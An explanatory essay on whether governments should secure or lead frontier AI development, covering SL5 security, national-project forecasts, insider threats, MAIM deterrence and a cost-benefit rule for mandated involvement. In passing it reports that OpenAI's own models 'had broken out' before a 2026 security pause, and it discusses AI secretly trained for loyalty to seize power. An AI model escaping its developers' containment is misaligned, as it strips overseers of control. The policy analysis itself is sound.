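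Forethought argues that a national project would attract earlier and more determined attacks, because it would convince China that AGI matters. The project might also be a bigger target. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of a government that replaces three companies of 100 employees each with a single project employing 1,000.

The same author expected that the US government could provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to two to five projects. If so, the state could protect the leading companies without merging them, and the need for SL5 would be a weak reason for a state-led project. This was one person's guess, and nobody is known to have brought a project to SL5. Vetted staff and specialists who can test defenses against secret attack techniques would probably be scarce. If the government had enough of these people for only one site, the case for a single project would be much stronger.

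### Does one project prevent abuse of power or concentrate it?

Forethought's main worry about a single Western project is that too few people would control it. Competing companies have the expertise to notice if another company is hiding something, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A single project would have no competitors to expose it or push it to sell its best models. If it also worked closely with the government, a small group could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and use it to seize power.

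Good design could reduce the danger. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could stop it from lobbying or investing in the media. But a government could reverse these protections, whereas competing companies have a reason to keep selling their best models whatever the policy is, because they would otherwise lose customers to their rivals. Forethought concluded that a single project was "probably net bad" for this reason, though it stressed its uncertainty.

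Belfield points out that a private company could make decisions affecting all of humanity without a democratic mandate, and that companies lack good safeguards against their own misuse of AI. A private race may also end with one winner, which would concentrate power in unelected people. Some LessWrong commenters thought it would matter little who held power if the AI itself took control. One did not want either a defense official or a company to rule forever, but preferred rule by almost any human group to humans losing control to AI. One author replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

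International control would help if the partners had real power over the project. Forethought, which tentatively favors an international project in its 2026 proposal, expects each country to fear domination by the others and therefore demand protections. The shared weights and shutdown switches would make those protections partly enforceable. The allies Belfield describes could do little more than complain or withdraw.

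Bostrom relies instead on a balance between the company and the government, with investors defending the company's independence. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline with just a letter, which suggests that this defense is fairly weak.

### How likely is a US project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a structured forecast on this question. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met for a three-hour online workshop. The study does not date the workshop, but it probably took place between November 2024, when the US-China commission published a report that one participant cited, and around May 2025, when the study appeared.

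Participants forecast who would build "AIR-10", the first AI system that makes leading teams' research on AI methods ten times faster. In principle, one could test this by comparing ten weeks of work without modern AI to one week with the new system. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build AIR-10 first, by the end of 2035. They estimated the probability that a US government-led project would build and acquire it, under the strict definition that requires control of both training and use.

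The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also divided the total among five forms.

| Form | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led group of laboratories | 14% | Officials need not pick a winner | Rivals may not cooperate well |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company already wants to build the system | Other strong companies would lose out |
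| Government laboratory | 4% | Officials could hire staff from private companies | Government laboratories are far behind |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand it | Employees might resign |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A rival country's breakthrough might demand it | Companies are trying to build the system anyway |

Participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it. A defense project might exclude foreign researchers from its staff.

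The participants thought the government was less likely to lead an AI project than the historical data alone would suggest. The organizers showed them 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of AI breakthroughs. Giving all five categories of innovation equal weight produced an estimated 59% chance of government leadership. Most participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but final answers stayed close to the first ones. Four thought the government would rather support private companies than lead, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before officials could organize a project.

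Three participants had argued that the political climate ruled out forcing a company to build the system. In 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the Commerce Department shut down the company's models, and the president discussed buying shares. None of these actions gave the government control of training, but the earlier figures of 3% for compulsion and 4% for nationalization now look rather low.

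Other changes make a state-led project less likely to develop advanced AI first. OpenAI expects automated AI researchers by 2028, which would leave officials little time to set up a project, and companies far outspend the government on AI. If AIR-10 comes soon, the government would almost certainly have to work through existing companies.

Nobody appears to have repeated the workshop, and it isn't clear whether a new group would give a higher or lower total. Congress could come close to the workshop's definition without founding a project if it combined the Frontier Act's power to suspend models with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's power to demand their weights. But the power to demand weights is meant for testing, and the state would lead the work only if it could also use the model for its own purposes.

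## Should government involvement be required at a set security level?

A law could require AI companies to accept government help once they have to protect a model at a set level, most plausibly SL5. The case for such a law rests on five premises:

1. Theft or sabotage of some models would gravely harm the public.
2. Preventing that harm requires SL5.
3. Companies cannot or will not reach SL5 alone.
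4. The state can supply what they lack.
5. The costs of involving the state are smaller than the harm avoided.

All five have to be true of the same model. For example, a model that helps amateurs make a known poison could do great harm, but SL3 might protect it well enough because no powerful state needs to steal it.

### How much harm would a theft do?

In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. It quotes Vice President Vance's claim that such governments have already "stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes. But it also says that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army. Better security at American companies would not stop a state from training that model. The harm from a theft is therefore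 limited to the progress the thief would not have made on its own. For a state six months behind, that is at most about six months, but those months matter far more if AI has started to automate AI research.

People also disagree about how dangerous the models are. Mitch and colleagues expect policy to depend on how officials perceive the risk, because there is so little experience with it. They quote Meta's chief AI scientist, who in 2023 called fears of societal threats from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Given what OpenAI's Astra can do, that view now looks wrong about cyberattacks, though it is harder to judge for other dangers. Still, the claim that some thefts would gravely harm the public seems sound for the few most capable models.

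### Does preventing that harm take SL5?

SL5 is meant to block the handful of operations that a top state cares about most. In May 2025, AI Frontiers corrected an article that had reported Sella Nevo as saying any national AI project would need SL5. Nevo's actual view was that a project needs SL5 only if it is so strategic that blocking those operations is critical.

Neither SL4 nor SL5 guarantees that a model won't be stolen, but SL4 might achieve most of the reduction in risk at a much lower cost. A government could also threaten thieves with sanctions or worse, though it would first have to detect the theft and work out who was responsible. These alternatives weaken the case for SL5 for most frontier models, but less so for a model that can do the work of a whole research staff, because a hostile state would probably accept sanctions to get one.

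### Why companies might not pay for it

Companies cannot investigate their staff as a state can, or test their systems against a state's secret techniques. Nevo's plan for IFP argues that their incentives will also keep them from doing enough, for two reasons that call for different remedies.

One reason a company may spend too little on security is an externality, a cost that falls on somebody other than whoever causes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost a company $20 billion and everyone else $180 billion. Stronger security costs $5 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. It would save the company an average of $2 billion a year, less than it costs, so the company declines. It would save society as a whole an average of $20 billion a year. A subsidy of a little over $3 billion a year would make the security worthwhile for the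 company without the government requiring it.

The other reason is competition. Suppose the same security work also delays the company's next model by three months, and the company loses $10 billion in profit to a rival that didn't wait. The subsidy now has to exceed $13 billion. But most of that lost profit has only moved from one company to another. If a law made both companies do the work, neither would fall behind the other, and most of the $10 billion loss would disappear. A legal requirement therefore addresses competitive pressure better than a subsidy does, at least among companies under the same law, but it doesn't remove the pressure from a competitor in China.

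Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that companies have their own reasons to invest in security, since they want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and that several have plenty of money and skilled staff. Anthropic reports that it implemented its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI halted valuable research in 2026 to rebuild its defenses. These are good reasons to doubt that companies will always choose speed over security. But OpenAI's pause lasted weeks and came after its own models had broken out, whereas SL5 requires years of spending to guard against a threat that may never become visible.

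Anthropic expects the higher safeguards to be much harder for a company to adopt alone. The GovAI commentary agrees that this is a real collective action problem, and adds that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has proposed such rules. According to The Decoder, they include security requirements for model weights and infrastructure.

Voluntary help is worth trying first where a company lacks only information or expertise. A company can easily accept a warning about a foreign intelligence service, but moving researchers into shielded rooms is expensive, and companies will probably decline that kind of help unless their competitors have to accept it too. Under Nevo's plan, adoption could be "required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily" as the need develops.

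### The state's own security record

US agencies have lost some of their most sensitive secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled security-clearance records, disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation data on 21.5 million people. The stolen data included answers to the SF-86 questionnaire and, by a later count, 5.6 million people's fingerprints. US officials suspected China. The agency's inspector general had warned for years about its weak security.

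That theft is directly relevant to proposals to have the state vet AI researchers. The vetting files would describe the debts, relatives and foreign contacts of the people with the most access to model weights. A foreign intelligence service that stole these files would know which researchers to approach and how.

Two years earlier, Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, had copied a vast number of classified documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) and given many of them to journalists. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognize that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". It began requiring two authorized people to approve sensitive tasks, watched staff for unusual behavior and carried out independent audits. The draft SL5 standard sets out much the same controls for companies.

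In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and nobody has publicly established how it got them. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. The next month EternalBlue helped spread NotPetya, which the US government blamed on the Russian military and estimated had caused $10 billion in damage. This is probably the closest precedent for the theft of a dangerous model, because somebody copied powerful software from one of the world's best-defended agencies and other attackers then used it against the public.

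Despite these failures, a company would almost certainly be safer with the NSA's warnings and attack tests than without them. The public hears about the secrets agencies lose far more often than the ones they keep, and the personnel office was a poorly defended civilian agency that nobody would choose to guard an AI model. But the failures are evidence against the claim that the state can close the gap completely. They are also a reason to prefer kinds of help that leave the weights with the company and put as little information as possible about its staff in government databases.

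### What would it cost?

Delay may be the biggest drawback. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years. If a company is only about six months ahead of its rivals, slow vetting could erase the lead that the security was meant to protect.

Losing foreign staff could harm security as well as research, because people who leave take their knowledge with them. In 1950 the US government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged Communist ties. Qian returned to China in 1955 and later led its missile program. If officials exclude an AI researcher on weak evidence, that researcher could likewise take years of algorithmic insights to a competitor.

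Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe or whether officials are using their access properly. It also discourages companies from sharing safety research. Mitch and colleagues add that strict rules could keep small firms out of the market and favor foreign competitors that don't face them. A rule that applied only at SL5 would spare nearly all small firms, but it would be very hard on one that reached a dangerous capability cheaply.

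Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute makes a broader case against government control, covering both outright ownership and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try competing ideas and customers find out which ones work. When the state owns part of an industry, officials have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop, and Thierer expects competition, innovation and free speech to suffer.

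This is a strong objection to giving government a directing role. It is weaker against a common security requirement, since Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a more sensible way to address concerns about AI. The objection would apply again if an agency used security rules to require everyone to use one company's chips or network design.

Whether the costs are smaller than the harm is the most uncertain part of the argument, because nobody has measured either.

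### What the argument does not justify

Even if all five premises are true, they justify only a securing role, though one that the law could make companies accept.

A case for having the government direct AI development needs three premises beyond the claims about theft: that companies would make gravely harmful decisions even if nobody could steal their models, that officials would make better decisions, and that giving the government this power would be less dangerous than leaving it with several companies. People who accept every claim about theft can reasonably reject all three.

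A law could help keep the roles apart by letting the agency reject a person or a building but not a research project, setting deadlines for vetting decisions, and allowing appeals to somebody outside the agency. However, nobody is known to have reached SL5, so a law that required it today would amount to a ban on training the models it covered. A government that wants only a securing role would have to phase the requirement in, or accept weaker protection until SL5 is possible.

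### Could very strong security start a war?

All of this assumes that better security makes the public safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that too much security could provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang leads AI at Meta.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust promises of restraint, and they would also be in danger if that country lost control of the AI, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks or missile strikes if necessary. If every government expects this, none will dare to race for superintelligence. Hendrycks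 and his coauthors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

MAIM depends on countries being able to see and disrupt each other's projects. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. On RAND's scale, that is roughly SL3 or SL4, since SL5 would keep rival states out too.

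Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore advise against heavy hardening. They compare it with missile defense, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. They also doubt that a company could protect its information from a superpower, partly because it would have to give up its Chinese employees. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They write that if a state hardened its project and refused to negotiate, others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps".

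Critics doubt that MAIM would keep the peace even if projects stayed vulnerable, partly because states might not know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps with no obvious point at which to respond. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, fears that the United States might mistakenly attack when China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a new training method that needs few chips. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a recognizable warning sign, that such an effort would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence has often worked without exact limits.

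Sabotage may also be too weak. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* observes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but neither side stopped its own project. A country that believes world domination is at stake might well accept a delay.

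In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr rejects the Cold War comparison. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace came from each side knowing the other could survive an attack and strike back, so vulnerable AI projects would make a first strike more tempting. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities while the United States and China promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict.

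Mazarr's plan depends partly on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no government faces a single moment of defeat. That assumption is weaker if AI takes over AI research and progress suddenly speeds up. Dispersal also conflicts with the draft SL5 standard's limits on linking sites.

A model from game theory suggests that rivals may attack whatever companies do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the American–Chinese race as a series of interactions, beginning with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. In that game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. If the real race works the same way, leaving projects open to attack invites damage without bringing peace. However,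 real governments interact repeatedly, which gives them reasons for restraint that a one-round game leaves out.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better chips and methods will probably make it temporary. There is little sign that governments have adopted MAIM, which is a good reason not to leave models poorly guarded today to support it.

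A project at SL5 would still be vulnerable. A large data center is visible to satellites, would not easily survive a missile strike, and depends on a few chip factories. SL5 would mainly take away the options of spying, theft and covert sabotage, leaving a frightened rival to choose between doing nothing and using violence. Most governments would probably do nothing, but the stakes make even a small chance of violence serious.

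Governments could reduce that danger by disclosing what a project is doing while keeping its weights secret. A country could declare how much computing power a site has and let foreign inspectors confirm what it is used for, without letting them copy anything. Hendrycks and Khoja want such verification, including AI-assisted inspections. It would not satisfy a rival that insists on being able to sabotage the project, and inspectors could be spies. But it addresses the panic that comes from not knowing what a project is doing, which is the more convincing half of their objection.

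### A break-even rule

A simple rule brings the considerations together. The state should require its involvement when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of theft without state involvement, p₁ is the chance with it, H is the harm a theft would do, and C is the yearly cost to society.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would do $200 billion of harm and that required government involvement would cut the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 8%. The requirement would then avoid an expected 0.12 × $200 billion, or $24 billion, of harm a year. It would cost $18 billion a year, made up of $6 billion for buildings, guards and tests, $8 billion for delay and $4 billion for lost staff. The requirement would be worth having because the harm avoided exceeds the cost.

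If the state is worse at security than it thinks, and the chance of theft falls only to 12% with the other figures unchanged, the harm avoided is $16 billion, which is less than the cost.

| Invented case | Yearly chance of theft | Harm avoided | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required involvement | 8% | $24 billion | $18 billion | $6 billion |
| Required involvement that works less well | 12% | $16 billion | $18 billion | −$2 billion |
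| Voluntary help that the company accepts | 12% | $16 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |

The last row shows why passing the test is not enough. Voluntary help achieves less than the working requirement, but it costs so much less that it is the better option if the company accepts it. If the chance of acceptance is below 75%, the expected gain from voluntary help falls under $6 billion and the requirement is better. The choice can therefore depend on what companies will do voluntarily, even when everyone agrees about the danger.

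The costs should include the risk of provoking a rival. If a foreign strike would do $5 trillion of harm and the requirement raises the annual probability of one by 0.1 percentage points, that adds $5 billion a year to the expected costs and leaves a net gain of $1 billion. At 0.2 points, the requirement does more harm than good.

The harm a theft would do also changes with time. In the working case, the requirement stops being worthwhile once that harm falls below $150 billion. This could happen within a year if anyone can download a similar model, so a sensible law would let the requirement lapse for older models.

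Nobody can estimate these figures with much confidence, and putting a dollar value on a catastrophe is partly a moral judgment. The rule also leaves out sabotage, which would need its own estimates of probability and harm. The rule is most useful for identifying which figure two people disagree about.

### What should trigger the requirement?

A law also has to specify when the duty begins. The duty could begin when a company reaches a certain security level, when its model reaches a certain capability, or when an official finds that the model needs protection.

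| Trigger | How people could game it | Why it could come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Security level | The company stops one level short | A careless company with a dangerous model never reaches it |
| Capability | The company runs weak tests, redefines the threshold or avoids declaring that a model has reached it | Tests follow training, and some take months |
| Official finding | Officials spare a favored company or punish a disliked one; companies withhold information | Officials learn about a model after its developer does, then have to deliberate |

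The security level is the worst of these triggers, because it gives companies a reason to keep their security low. It makes more sense for the law to first identify a dangerous model and then require SL5 for it.

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the actual danger, but the developer usually controls the evidence that it has been reached. GovAI reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching a threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. The February 2026 version also dropped an earlier threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and kept only the more demanding test of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a legal duty should not depend on a definition that the regulated company can change.

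Even honest developers can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model is clearly close but nobody can show that it has crossed. A law could deal with this by requiring government involvement unless the company shows that its model is below the threshold. That would put the burden of proof on the party with the best information, but it would also cause some false alarms.

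An official finding can be made before training starts and can draw on secret intelligence, such as a warning that a particular company is a foreign spy agency's top target. But the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how much an official can do on a thin legal basis and with little outside review. Written criteria, an expiry date and a quick route to court would limit abuse, though each would also give a company more ways to delay.

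Capability should probably be the main trigger, with the government setting thresholds and outsiders testing whether models reach them. Officials could also add a model based on intelligence reports, subject to review by a judge. Because SL5 takes years to prepare, a forecast would have to trigger the first duties. A company that expects to automate its research within two years could start by submitting building plans and sending the future custodians of its model weights for vetting. If the forecast proved wrong, the company would have wasted some money and paperwork, but it would not yet have moved its researchers into a Red Zone.
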